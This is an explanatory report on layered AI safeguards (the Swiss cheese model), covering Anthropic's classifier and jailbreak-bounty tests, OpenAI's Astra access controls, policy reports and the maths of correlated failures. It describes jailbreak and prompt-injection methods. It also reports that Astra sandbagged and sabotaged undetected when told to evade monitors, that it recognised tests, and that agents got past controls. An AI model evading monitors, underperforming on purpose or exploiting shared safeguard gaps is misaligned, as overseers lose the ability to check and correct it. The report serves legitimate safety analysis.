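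Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) introduced provisions for regular "Risk Reports", including publishing them and having outsiders review them, and by July the company had reached version 3.4. Anthropic also judged that the ASL-3 standard had proved feasible, and said that some other companies had adopted similar classifiers against biological weapons. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have followed Anthropic's example and adopted frameworks of this kind since 2023. The argument from layering could be much stronger if outside reviewers asked companies to test safeguards together and publish what got through.

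### Who can use Astra's cyber abilities

Access controls are especially useful for an ability that can be valuable or dangerous depending on who uses it. For example, a security team and an attacker both want to find the flaws in the team's software. If Astra refused to help anyone find them, it would be useless to the security team.

OpenAI therefore planned to release these abilities in stages. At first, only "alpha testers", a handful of partners according to Fortune (2026), would have full access. A programme called Daybreak Blue would then extend access to more people doing defensive work. Everybody else gets a version that, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, refuses more advanced tasks such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit, a working demonstration of how to attack a flaw. OpenAI also makes Astra refuse more requests from accounts it considers high-risk, and uses more context when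 monitoring them. That could help against someone who spreads a harmful request over several conversations, provided that OpenAI has already noticed the account.

In the Swiss cheese picture, access control would be a slice in front of the others, but for Astra it also changes the slices behind it. A tester who has passed OpenAI's checks gets fewer refusals because the company relies on the checks instead. If an attacker steals the tester's password, that one theft gets the attacker past both the access controls and some of the refusals. Monitoring might still catch the misuse, but the attacker faces fewer layers than an ordinary customer would.

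Companies can make this less likely by continuing to check users after giving them access. Shah and colleagues suggest asking users to identify themselves and say what they intend to do, then monitoring whether their requests match. They compare this with banking. American banks have to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers split large transactions into smaller ones, until the authorities made that an offence too. A chatbot user can similarly split a dangerous question into harmless ones.

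Staged access also gives a company time to discover problems while few people can exploit them. However, evidence from a handful of partners may not hold for a much larger group, and OpenAI has commercial reasons to expand access. Fortune reported that the company regards defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue. In *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), Axios reported the company's warning that the safeguards may mistake legitimate work for misuse. OpenAI intends to adjust them so that they interrupt legitimate work less often. Looser safeguards could well be justified, but OpenAI's argument for the launch would not automatically apply to them.

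Access controls do much less to prevent harm that Astra causes on its own initiative. Even if a vetted tester gave Astra an innocent task, Astra could attack a system it had no permission to access while carrying out the task. Astra's alignment and OpenAI's monitoring would then have to prevent the harm.

### Living with a weak layer

Developers sometimes weaken a layer on purpose. Anthropic exempts vetted users from some of its classifiers' restrictions because legitimate scientific work can look like work on a weapon. Its policy required it to show that other controls gave "equivalent levels of assurance" for these users. This condition is sensible because it covers the people whom the classifiers no longer check. Anthropic vets their organisations, reviews their security, monitors how they use the model and watches for stolen credentials. It describes these controls in some detail but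 doesn't measure whether they replace the protection it removed.

In other cases nobody knows how to make the layer strong. Researchers dispute whether current "unlearning" methods remove dangerous knowledge from a model or only make it harder to reach. Shah and colleagues think the methods could still be useful where a company keeps tight control of the weights, because recovering the knowledge would take more effort. This is a reasonable use of an imperfect layer, but only if the weights stay secure.

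In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI called its ability to detect and contain harmful actions a "second layer of defense", but also wrote that such safeguards "cannot replace good alignment". The company hopes that future models will never trigger them. It therefore does not treat monitoring as an excuse for a badly aligned model.

Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. When OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in tests without being detected, and sometimes it could also commit sabotage undetected. OpenAI released it anyway, noting that these results came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security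 and safety restrictions overall. In effect, OpenAI accepted a weaker second layer because it believed the first had become stronger.

That could be a good trade, but only if the evidence for better alignment doesn't itself depend on the monitoring, and some of it might. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol did. Astra may have behaved better, but it would also have received fewer flags if its reasoning revealed less and the flagging system missed more misbehaviour as a result. The honeypot tests are more convincing because an attack on a planted target is visible in the model's actions, whatever it writes beforehand.

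A model may behave well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. On 9 September OpenAI revised the system card to say that the absence of observed failures did not establish that Astra was reliable in other settings. It advised readers to consider the results together with the remaining failures, the signs that Astra could tell when it was being tested, and the limits of the monitoring.

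## How do policy documents use it?

Policy documents mostly use the Swiss cheese model to give advice. The international scientific reports on AI safety call layered protection helpful, and the 2026 edition includes a drawing of the cheese, but their advice is not legally binding. The European Union legally requires companies that develop the most advanced models to manage serious risks, but lets them decide how many layers of protection to use.

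### From a heading to a drawing

Governments commissioned the international report at a November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 30 countries, the EU and the UN nominate experts to comment on the drafts. It covers general-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots, which can do many kinds of task.

The May 2024 interim edition of *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) devotes a passage to the Swiss cheese model. It argues that advanced AI models are hard to manage because they have many uses, change quickly and are difficult to understand. Developers may therefore need experts from several fields, and people from affected communities, to help them decide which risks matter most. For the same reasons, nobody should rely on a single line of defence, and "multiple independent and overlapping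 layers of defence" may be advisable so that if one fails, the others still work.

"Overlapping" layers guard against the same danger, but they are not necessarily "independent", because they can still fail together. The interim edition mentions research in which chatbots were more likely to take harmful actions in languages that were rare in their training data. Suppose a company uses an input filter and an output filter to stop people getting bomb-making instructions. The filters overlap, but if both were trained on very little Swahili, they may both miss the same conversation. The Swiss cheese passage doesn't explain how to find out whether overlapping layers are also independent.

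The first full edition, from January 2025, keeps almost the same sentence but puts it under "defence in depth", with Swiss cheese as another name for the idea. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) adds an example from public health. Vaccines, masks and hand-washing can together reduce infections substantially, although none of them is completely effective. This is a good reason to combine imperfect measures, but such measures can also fail together, because somebody who distrusts health officials may refuse both the vaccine and the mask.

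The 2025 edition also extends the layers beyond the model to the "broader ecosystem", including controls on training data, such as certain DNA sequences, and on the equipment and reagents that an attacker would need. The person in the earlier bacterium example would still have to buy supplies, and a supplier who refused the order could prevent the attack even if every filter had failed.

Bengio also writes that layers can help against accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, but are not generally sufficient for "systemic risks", such as job losses or a market that depends on a few companies. For example, if a publisher lawfully replaces its translators with a chatbot, a filter has no harmful request to block.

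*International AI Safety Report: Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) reported that by November 2025 developers were adopting defence in depth, as earlier documents had advised, to limit the damage when a single safeguard fails. They were combining safeguards in training, deployment and post-deployment monitoring.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the February 2026 edition, makes the fullest use of the metaphor, with a "Swiss cheese diagram" whose layers are technical, organisational and societal measures. For the technical layers, a developer might combine a safety-trained model with input filters, output filters and content monitors. According to the diagram's caption, current techniques have flaws, but layering them "can offer much stronger protection against risks".

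That is true if the techniques miss different things, but the caption doesn't say how much stronger the protection would be. Elsewhere, Bengio and colleagues describe the limited evidence on how well safeguards work in real use as a key challenge for policymakers. They report some progress against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model will read. The developers' own figures show these attacks succeeding less often than they used to, but the success rate within ten attempts is still fairly high. These figures compare one model with another, so they don't show how much each additional layer helps.

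By design, the 2025 and 2026 editions make no specific policy recommendations. "May be advisable" is therefore about as strong as their wording could be, and it is not a standard that companies have to meet.

### Where the reports found the model

The reports took the Swiss cheese model from machine learning researchers rather than from Reason. The interim edition's Swiss cheese passage cites Hendrycks's textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. The acknowledgements thank Hendrycks, and the writing group included Mantas Mazeika, who worked with him on *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). The 2026 report repeats the example of vaccines and masks and cites *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which contains Hendrycks's first Swiss cheese drawing.

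In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues cite two sources for their definition of defence in depth: Ee and colleagues, and a review by Mulgund, Singh and colleagues (2025) of ways to counter attacks on AI. Ee and colleagues list the Swiss cheese model alongside similar ideas from older industries, including "layers of prevention analysis" from chemical plants and the "web of prevention" from biosecurity.

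According to Ee and colleagues, most definitions of defence in depth share the principle that "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon". A company could satisfy this by adding a second filter that misses the same requests as the first. The 2026 edition's definition is stricter because it calls the layers independent, but it doesn't explain how a developer would establish that they are. The 2025 edition touches on a deeper difficulty when it mentions, shortly before the Swiss cheese passage, that accidents can have more complex causes than failed components.

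### Advice, duties and evidence

The Singapore Consensus, which AI scientists from several countries produced in 2025, sets out research priorities in three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems already in use. It presents these areas as a form of defence in depth, so the slices are fields of research, as they were in Hendrycks's first drawing. The Consensus doesn't require companies to install anything, and its argument, like Hendrycks's case for funding several fields, doesn't depend on the slices failing independently.

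The EU's AI Act entered into force in 2024, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice followed in 2025 to help companies comply with it. Signing the Code is voluntary, and more than two dozen companies had signed by December 2025, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Companies that don't sign still have to obey the Act.

For the most advanced models, the Code covers evaluations, risk assessment and mitigation, information security, and the reporting of serious incidents. Under its safety and security chapter, safeguards should withstand attacks such as jailbreaks. The chapter's examples include data filtering, trained refusals, and filters on inputs and outputs. A company that used all of these could reasonably describe the result as defence in depth.

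However, the duty is to deal with the risk, and a company could try to do this with one excellent safeguard or five mediocre ones. If it chose five, it would not automatically have to prove that they fail independently, though a regulator who doubted them could still ask how many attacks get past all five. The IAEA, by contrast, expects the levels of defence in nuclear plants to be independent.

Other laws focus on disclosure, such as California's SB 53, which sets transparency requirements for companies' safety frameworks and incident reporting. This could help outsiders notice that a company has counted the same protection twice, but disclosure alone doesn't strengthen weak layers. Bengio and colleagues think it is too early to know how such laws will affect companies' practices or the risks.

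Official guidance in Britain and the United States also deals with evidence. The UK AI Security Institute has worked on safety cases, the structured arguments that Google DeepMind's researchers also want developers to use. Bengio and colleagues cite the institute's *Safety Cases* (2025), by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, and for red teaming they cite *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), a draft from the US AI Safety Institute, which was part of the standards agency NIST.

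Neither method requires layers. But if a developer argues that a disaster is very unlikely because three safeguards would all have to fail, a reviewer can ask for evidence that the safeguards don't tend to fail together, such as results from a red team that attacked all three at once.

A developer writing a safety case may leave out an important risk. In the 2025 edition, Bengio mentions that a red team of outside experts could write an opposing "risk case" for reviewers to read alongside the safety case. This would be particularly useful for layered safeguards, because the people who built the layers may not think of an event that disables several of them.

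### When different organisations hold the slices

The slices in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* all belong to one organisation, so a manager rushing to release a model could weaken them all at once. Many industries try to reduce this problem by making different groups responsible for taking risks, overseeing them and auditing the results. The 2025 international report recommends considering this arrangement, called the Three Lines of Defence, for AI companies. But if all three groups answer to the same executives, they may still face the same pressure.

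Policy documents can divide the slices, or safeguards, among separate organisations. An auditor can examine the developer's claims, a regulator can order changes if the law gives it that power, and a cloud provider can stop running a customer's software. These organisations don't all lose money when a developer delays a launch, so commercial pressure is less likely to weaken every slice at once.

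They can also notice different things. A developer sees what people ask its model, while a cloud provider may see how much computing power a customer uses. Bengio and colleagues describe hardware monitoring that could check whether a data centre is running only authorised processes. This might reveal a stolen model in use, which the developer's own filters could not detect. However, some of these techniques need specialised hardware, and they can't detect every kind of threat.

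Separate organisations may still depend on the same evidence. In a hypothetical case, a developer tests a model without internet access, although customers will use it with a web browser. An auditor checks the developer's calculations and finds no mistakes. A regulator confirms that the audit took place, and a cloud provider agrees to host the model because the regulator raised no objection. All four organisations have approved the model, but only the developer has tested it, and without the browser. The drawing would show four slices, even though they all have the same hole.

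This is a realistic danger. Bengio and colleagues report that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test their models, and that standardised external audits of companies' safety frameworks don't exist. There is also no established way to check a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before it releases a model. An auditor or regulator may therefore have to rely mostly on what the developer provides.

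Outside testing would help, especially if the testers can choose their own methods. Bengio and colleagues note that external red teams can discover things that internal teams miss, although limited access often makes their work harder. If they find nothing, that doesn't prove that the risk is low. The developer and the auditor could also reach the same wrong conclusion if the model recognises both of their tests, as models increasingly can. Records of how the model behaves in real use would give the auditor a better check, since they don't come from a test.

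The layers outside AI companies can be more independent. A laboratory supplier's customer checks don't depend on a chatbot's filters, so a criminal who fools the filters with clever wording still has to get past the supplier. But if the AI company and the supplier both trust the same university e-mail address, one stolen account could give the criminal access to the chatbot's restricted functions and to the reagents.

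Dividing responsibility also means that each organisation may assume another has dealt with a risk, a problem that doesn't arise with two filters in the same product. The developer might expect the supplier to stop dangerous orders, while the supplier expects the developer to stop dangerous questions. Bengio and colleagues say that limited information sharing between the organisations is a difficulty, and that policymakers still need to work out which ones can best reduce each risk.

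Sharing more information would help, but the kind of information matters. If a supplier reports a suspicious order, the developer can look for related conversations that it might otherwise have ignored. But the developer may skip its own check if the supplier only reports that a customer is trustworthy, and so repeat any mistake the supplier made.

### Robinson's call for nuclear-style layers

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, publicly argued for more layers of safety when he left the company in autumn 2026. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, which sets safety rules for OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*.

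In an essay for *The Atlantic*, Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", as Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports. He thinks this approach has become too dangerous. Under what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, it releases models and improves the safeguards as problems appear. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* quotes Robinson's objection that this "guarantees periodic failures". He pointed to recent incidents in which AI agents got past OpenAI's controls.

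Robinson wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". Like Reason, he expects people to make mistakes and wants companies to arrange their work so that one mistake can't lead to disaster. He also wants companies to hire safety experts from other high-risk industries.

It is less clear how far he wants governments to enforce this. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* presents his argument as a call for regulation, but the passages it quotes are about how companies should operate. The difference matters because, as Bengio explains in the interim report, some regulators require nuclear operators to estimate the probability of certain accidents and keep it below a fixed limit. In his example, the limit for a release of radioactive material beyond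 the plant is one in a million.

AI companies' safety frameworks typically have no numerical limits of this kind, and a regulator could not easily introduce them because the methods for calculating such risks in AI are still immature. Robinson argues that the industry has not properly defined alignment, and that models may behave well in tests but differently afterwards. Nuclear engineers designing a layer against a reactor meltdown know what they are trying to prevent, but an AI company adding a layer against misalignment may not know what to look for, or be able to trust a test that finds nothing. Robinson therefore calls for new science as well as more safeguards.

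Iterative deployment also has some merit. The 2025 international report lists releasing a model in stages as a way to learn before a full release. Robinson's objection is strongest when the first failure could be catastrophic, because the company might not survive to learn from it, and weaker when failures are limited and the company can detect and repair them before they spread.

On 29 September, a few days before the press reported Robinson's essay, AI executives met at the White House and committed to internal controls and outside analysts. The Straits Times describes these commitments as self-regulation, in contrast to government rules. Outside analysts could add a useful slice if they run their own tests and can publish the results. But if they find a serious hole and the company still wants to release the model, a voluntary commitment gives them no legal power to stop it.

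## How much safety do extra layers add?

A layer's standalone failure rate is a poor guide to how much safety it adds to existing layers. In tests published in 2025 and 2026, some extra layers caught almost everything the other layers missed, while others caught nothing new. The most useful ones usually worked differently from the other layers.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) contains the complaint that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". The rule for calculating a layer's worth is simple, but it requires numbers that developers rarely publish.

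### The rule for joint failure

Suppose a harmful request has to get past three layers, A, B and C. The chance that it gets past all of them is:

P(all fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails given A failed) × P(C fails given A and B failed)

This holds for any three layers. The second term covers only the requests that A missed, and B may do much worse on those than on harmful requests in general. If the layers fail independently, the conditions after "given" make no difference, and the rule reduces to multiplying the three separate failure rates. *CivicShield* does this with the failure rates of its seven layers.

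If three layers, A, B and C, each miss 10% of harmful requests and fail independently, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of those requests, which is one in 1,000. But if B misses half of the requests that get past A, and C misses 80% of those that get past both, the combined miss rate is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 4%. That is 40 times as high, even though each layer could still miss exactly 10% when tested separately. Separate miss rates of 10% are compatible with any combined rate from zero, if no request gets past all three, to 10%, if all three miss the same requests.

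For two layers, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write the rule in terms of correlation, which is 0 when the layers fail independently and 1 when they always fail together. If p₁ and p₂ are the separate failure rates and ρ is the correlation, then:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first part multiplies the two miss rates, and the second adds the joint failures that arise because the layers tend to fail on the same occasions. For two layers that each miss 10%, the formula gives 1% plus ρ times 9%. A correlation of only 0.1 therefore nearly doubles the joint failure rate, from 1% to 1.9%, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 5.5%.

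Correlation matters even more for good layers. If two layers each miss 1% of harmful requests, multiplying those rates gives a joint miss rate of 1 in 10,000. With a correlation of 0.1 between their failures, the joint rate is about 11 in 10,000. If a developer improves both layers without reducing that correlation, multiplication underestimates the joint rate by a growing factor.

Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a correlated second layer can still be worth having. If two layers each fail 10% of the time and their failures have a correlation of 0.5, the second layer stops 45% of what the first misses. This is half of the 90% that a developer would expect if the layers were independent.

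### False alarms add up

Every request, harmful or harmless, has to get past all the filters, so adding filters can also block more harmless requests. If three filters each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests, independently of one another, together they let through 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 97%, and block about 3%.

When harmful requests are rare, extra filters can wrongly block many harmless requests for each additional harmful one they stop. Imagine a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and filters that each miss 10% of the harmful ones and wrongly block 1% of the harmless ones. One filter stops 90 harmful requests and wrongly blocks about 10,000 harmless ones. Three independent filters stop nearly all 100, but wrongly block about 29,700. The second and third filters together stop about ten more harmful requests and wrongly block almost 20,000 more harmless ones. A company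 might gladly accept that if each harmful request could lead to a biological weapon, but probably not if the harmful requests were for insulting poems.

If the three filters all flag the same harmless requests, the total false-alarm rate stays at 1%. Correlated errors therefore reduce total false alarms but let more attacks through. This makes it hard to choose layers, because filters different enough to miss different attacks may well also flag different harmless requests.

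A company can limit the total share of harmless requests blocked by raising each filter's threshold until each wrongly blocks about a third of 1%, but then more harmful requests get through. A fair test of an extra layer compares systems that refuse the same share of harmless requests. Otherwise, the system with more layers may catch more harmful requests only because it is stricter.

### Adding classifiers to a model

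Anthropic published one of the first tests that added safety layers to a language model one at a time. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) cite Reason and describe their input and output classifiers as complementary parts of a Swiss cheese model. They based the classifiers' training examples on a list of permitted and forbidden content, which they call a "constitution".

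Anthropic first invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more and submitted 113 reports, none of which contained all ten answers in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was too much for a commercial product.

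Anthropic then ran a random tenth of the attackers' prompts through versions of the system with increasing protection. It counted an attack as successful if the answer had at least half the detail of an unprotected model's. About 16% of the prompts succeeded against a model without safety training, and about 14% against one with it. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%.

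The prompts and the grading stayed the same, so these figures show that later layers caught attacks that earlier ones missed. The input classifier stopped about six in seven of the attacks that got past the model's training, and the output classifier stopped about three quarters of the rest. To tell whether the two classifiers fail independently, one would also need to know how many of the prompts the output classifier misses on its own.

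Only 16% of the prompts succeeded against a model with no safety training. Sharma and colleagues think this is because the attackers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers, so even a model that didn't refuse often failed to give the answer they wanted. The attackers wrote the prompts for the complete system and would probably have written different ones for a model without classifiers. The modest benefit of safety training in this test, from 16% to 14%, may therefore be a poor guide to its value elsewhere.

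One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was an engineering fault. The system sent users up to 128 tokens, or fragments of words, after the output classifier had flagged the answer. The classifier had worked, so its miss rate would not have revealed the problem.

Anthropic's second test used more practical classifiers and a constitution about chemical weapons. The attacks were automatically generated and included kinds the classifiers had not been trained on. They succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and less than 5% of the time with both classifiers in place. The classifiers must therefore have stopped at least 94% of the attacks that would have worked against the model alone. They raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, and by more on questions about chemistry. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running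 the model.

This is good evidence that classifiers add a lot to safety training. It is weaker evidence about the value of having two classifiers, because the test added both at once. The evidence is also limited because Anthropic built the classifiers, generated the attacks and graded the results, and because the attacks didn't adapt to the defences.

Sharma and colleagues used multiplication again to illustrate how much the classifiers might hinder someone making a weapon. They imagined a process with 50 steps that must all succeed. A person has a 95% chance of completing a step with a full answer from the model and a 50% chance with a partial one. Based on their best attacker's results, they assumed a 60% chance of a full answer at each step and a partial answer otherwise. Under these assumptions, the classifiers make completing all 50 steps roughly 100,000 times less likely.

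Almost all of that reduction comes from assuming the steps are independent. Suppose instead that 60% of attackers have a jailbreak that works at every step, and the others get partial answers throughout. The chance of a full answer at each step is still 60%, but the attackers with the jailbreak do as well as they would without any classifiers. The classifiers then reduce the overall chance of success by only about 40%. Sharma and colleagues say their model is illustrative and that real steps depend on one another, so the 100,000 figure shouldn't be quoted as an estimate of safety.

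### One classifier instead of two

Anthropic greatly improved its next system by removing a layer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could exploit the division of work between the two older classifiers. The output classifier received the answer without the question, so it could miss a harmful answer whose meaning was clear only in context. The researchers replaced both classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the preceding conversation.

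They then built two versions that need less computation. In the two-stage version, a small classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In the production version, the first stage is a probe, a simple calculation that checks the protected model's internal activity for signs of harmful content.

The table compares the four systems. A serious failure is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

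| System | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Serious failures found | Failures per million attack queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

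The single exchange classifier had less than half the failure rate of the older pair and refused less traffic, though it cost more to run. Anyone judging safety by the number of slices would have picked the wrong system. Cunningham and colleagues tested the exchange classifier alone, but note that a company could still put an output classifier behind it.

The smaller differences in the table may not mean much, since one failure in 198,000 queries is hardly different from two in 226,000. Anthropic also changed the model it was protecting, some of the questions, the rewards for attackers and the models it made the classifiers from, so the table compares four products and can't isolate the effect of one layer. No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but outside experts did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

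Cunningham and colleagues also ran a cleaner experiment on about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges. They tested the probe and two external classifiers, alone and in pairs, and set every system to refuse 0.1% of a collection of everyday conversations so that no combination could score better just by being stricter.

The probe and the better external classifier together let through the fewest attacks, and did substantially better than either alone. Combining the two external classifiers improved only modestly on their separate results, although that pair took more compute to run. The probe's scores also agreed less with the classifier's than the two classifiers' scores agreed with each other. All three were trained on the same kind of examples, so the difference probably comes from the probe's access to the model's internal workings. This supports the idea that monitoring those workings can catch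 things that monitoring the model's text misses. Anthropic chose the best weighting for each pair using the test data, which may make the results look somewhat better than they are, but equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the classifier.

These combinations differ somewhat from slices of cheese. A request that one slice blocks can't get through, but this system averages the two scores, so a low score from the probe can cancel a high score from the classifier. In the production version, the probe also handles about 94.5% of traffic alone and passes only 5.5% to the classifier, much like the pair of detectors that Shah and colleagues suggested. This accounts for much of the saving in computation, and it makes the quality of the probe crucial.

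### Two layers that cover each other's weaknesses

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example of two safeguards making up for each other's weaknesses. The study, by researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, examined models whose weights anyone can download and therefore retrain or run without filters.

They trained several models from scratch with the same design and the same amount of text. For some, they first removed biology documents that might help someone make a weapon. The stricter of their two filters removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. They also applied circuit breaking, a kind of further training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, to some of the filtered and unfiltered models. They tested all the models on biology questions that stand in for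 dangerous knowledge without being dangerous themselves.

Filtering and circuit breaking both lowered the models' scores on these questions with little effect on their other abilities, but the two methods performed very differently under attack.

| Attack | Filtering alone | Circuit breaking alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining the model on the dangerous subject | Resisted for up to 10,000 steps | Gave way much sooner | Resisted about as well as filtering, or slightly better |
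| Giving the model a text that contains the answer | Failed | Resisted | Resisted |
| Retraining, then giving it the text | Failed | Failed | Failed |

Data filtering works because the model never learned the material, so an attacker has to teach it almost from the beginning. But the model can still understand a relevant document if someone supplies one. In the earlier bacterium example, a perfect filter would have kept the doctoral thesis out of the training data, but the user could have pasted it into the chat. Circuit breaking makes the model bad at using such a text, but it is easy to undo. Even retraining on harmless encyclopedia articles quickly removed its effect.

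The last row of the table shows why each layer has to keep working for as long as the other depends on it. An attacker can remove the circuit breaking by retraining the model, then get around the filtering by supplying text. In terms of the rule for joint failure, circuit breaking was unlikely to fail on the supplied texts that filtering couldn't handle, but retraining raised that chance. A company can prevent the retraining by keeping its weights secure and not letting customers retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues add that someone who can find the right text could also read it without the model, so the model's help may be limited in such cases.

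O'Brien and colleagues also tried a third layer, mixing deliberately false biology into the training data in the hope that a misinformed model would be even safer than an ignorant one. Instead, this often raised the filtered models' scores on tests of the dangerous subject. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better. If so, the layer may not have made the models more dangerous, but it didn't add the protection it was meant to.

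All these results come from testing fairly small models (6.9 billion parameters) on factual questions. They don't show how much a larger model with the same safeguards would help someone in a laboratory.

### Testing layers separately and together

In 2026 several researchers tried to measure how much safeguards overlap. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested five layers of checks on the actions of AI agents, which can delete a database or publish a password. Yang gave each layer the same 560 harmful actions. One layer was a set of 174 fixed rules that search the text of an action for suspicious patterns. The other four were "judges", language models asked to decide whether the action should go ahead.

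The rules missed 13.4% of the actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%. Multiplying these rates gives an expected 1.4% of actions missed by both, and the actual figure was 1.3%, or seven actions. For two judges that each missed 10.5%, the same calculation gives 1.1%, but both missed 5.2%, or 29 actions.

A judge with a 10.5% miss rate let through about 59 actions. The rules caught all but seven of those, whereas a second judge caught only about half. Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers. Any two judges were equivalent to about 1.2 to 1.6 layers, and the rules with one judge were equivalent to about 1.8 to 2.1.

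Improving a layer's own score didn't always improve the stack. When Yang added a package of rules about cloud computing, the rule layer's miss rate fell by a fifth, but a stack of three judges and the rules caught nothing new because the judges were already catching the extra cases. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of the actions on its own, yet it caught a few that got past three judges.

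This fits Dung and Mai's argument that researchers should often prefer a safety technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that shares its weaknesses with the rest. But Yang's results suggest that a layer has to be reasonably good at its job as well as different from the others, because the crude list added far less than the full set of rules did.

The rules would probably do worse elsewhere. Developers had tuned or patched them using many of the actions in the test. The rules missed more than half of the harmful actions from an outside collection, and on that collection, the benefit of adding a judge was about midway between what fully independent layers and completely overlapping layers would give. Nobody in the test was trying to get past the layers, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that none of them matched.

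The judges in Yang's study sometimes referred an action to a human reviewer instead of blocking it. Counting these referrals as misses instead of catches reversed five of the study's conclusions, and counting them as catches always favoured the judge that referred the most. A referral passes the action to another layer, so its value depends on what the reviewer does.

Alotaibi and Ahmed, at King Fahd University, tested a stack of seven safeguards on two older open models. On the weaker model, Vicuna-7B, their main attack succeeded 74% of the time without any safeguards. They then tested each safeguard alone against a version of the attack tailored to it. A guard model, a separate classifier, reduced the success rate to 3%. One other safeguard reduced it to 65%, and the remaining five had no detectable effect. A Swiss cheese diagram of this system would show seven slices, although one provided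 almost all the measured protection. A different kind of attack succeeded 19% of the time against the guard model.

The study also clarifies what different tests can show. Attacking two safeguards separately can show that both fail to prevent, say, instructions for making a bomb. But the attacker may have used a different message each time, and the second safeguard might have blocked the message that got past the first. Testing both on the same messages still doesn't show how they will work together when a company deploys them, because one layer can change the text that the next one receives. Researchers have to attack the assembled system to find that out.

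When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the assembled stack, it performed worse than they would have estimated from the layers' separate results. More attacks got through than estimated in every comparison precise enough to show a difference. The stack also refused 83% of the harmless test prompts, compared with an estimated 60%.

A system that refuses 83% of harmless prompts is useless for most purposes. Alotaibi and Ahmed had set each of the four safeguards with adjustable thresholds to block just 1% of a collection of general instructions, but that rate didn't carry over to other harmless prompts. A company that adjusts its filters on everyday conversations could likewise find that they block many harmless questions from toxicologists and security engineers.

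## Do AI safeguards share weaknesses?

Safeguards built from trained models probably share weaknesses, and the more similar they are, the more of their holes are likely to line up. The most direct evidence comes from Yang and from Cunningham and colleagues, who ran several safeguards on the same requests. Cunningham and colleagues' production version is the closest of the tested systems to a deployed product.

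These tests show overlap but little about its causes. Research on the causes covers programs that students wrote in the 1980s, a theoretical comparison of alignment methods, multiple-choice exams, and models trained on lists of numbers. These studies can suggest where holes are likely to line up, but they didn't measure how often an attack gets past a company's actual filters.

### How the holes come to line up

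Suppose a company builds a chatbot from three trained parts: an assistant that refuses harmful requests, an input classifier and an output classifier. It makes all three from the same base model, because a model that understands language well is a good starting point for each job. All three therefore start out interpreting text the same way. The base model may, for example, treat anything that looks like a knitting pattern as harmless, because every knitting pattern in its training data was. If later training doesn't include any dangerous patterns, all three parts may keep treating them as harmless. Someone could then disguise a request for bomb-making instructions as a knitting pattern, and the assistant might decode it and answer without either classifier flagging anything.

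A shared gap is dangerous when the assistant can do a task without recognising what the task is for. It is less worrying when the assistant lacks the knowledge to help. If the base model never learned about a rare chemical, the classifiers may not recognise the name, but the assistant probably can't give useful advice about it either.

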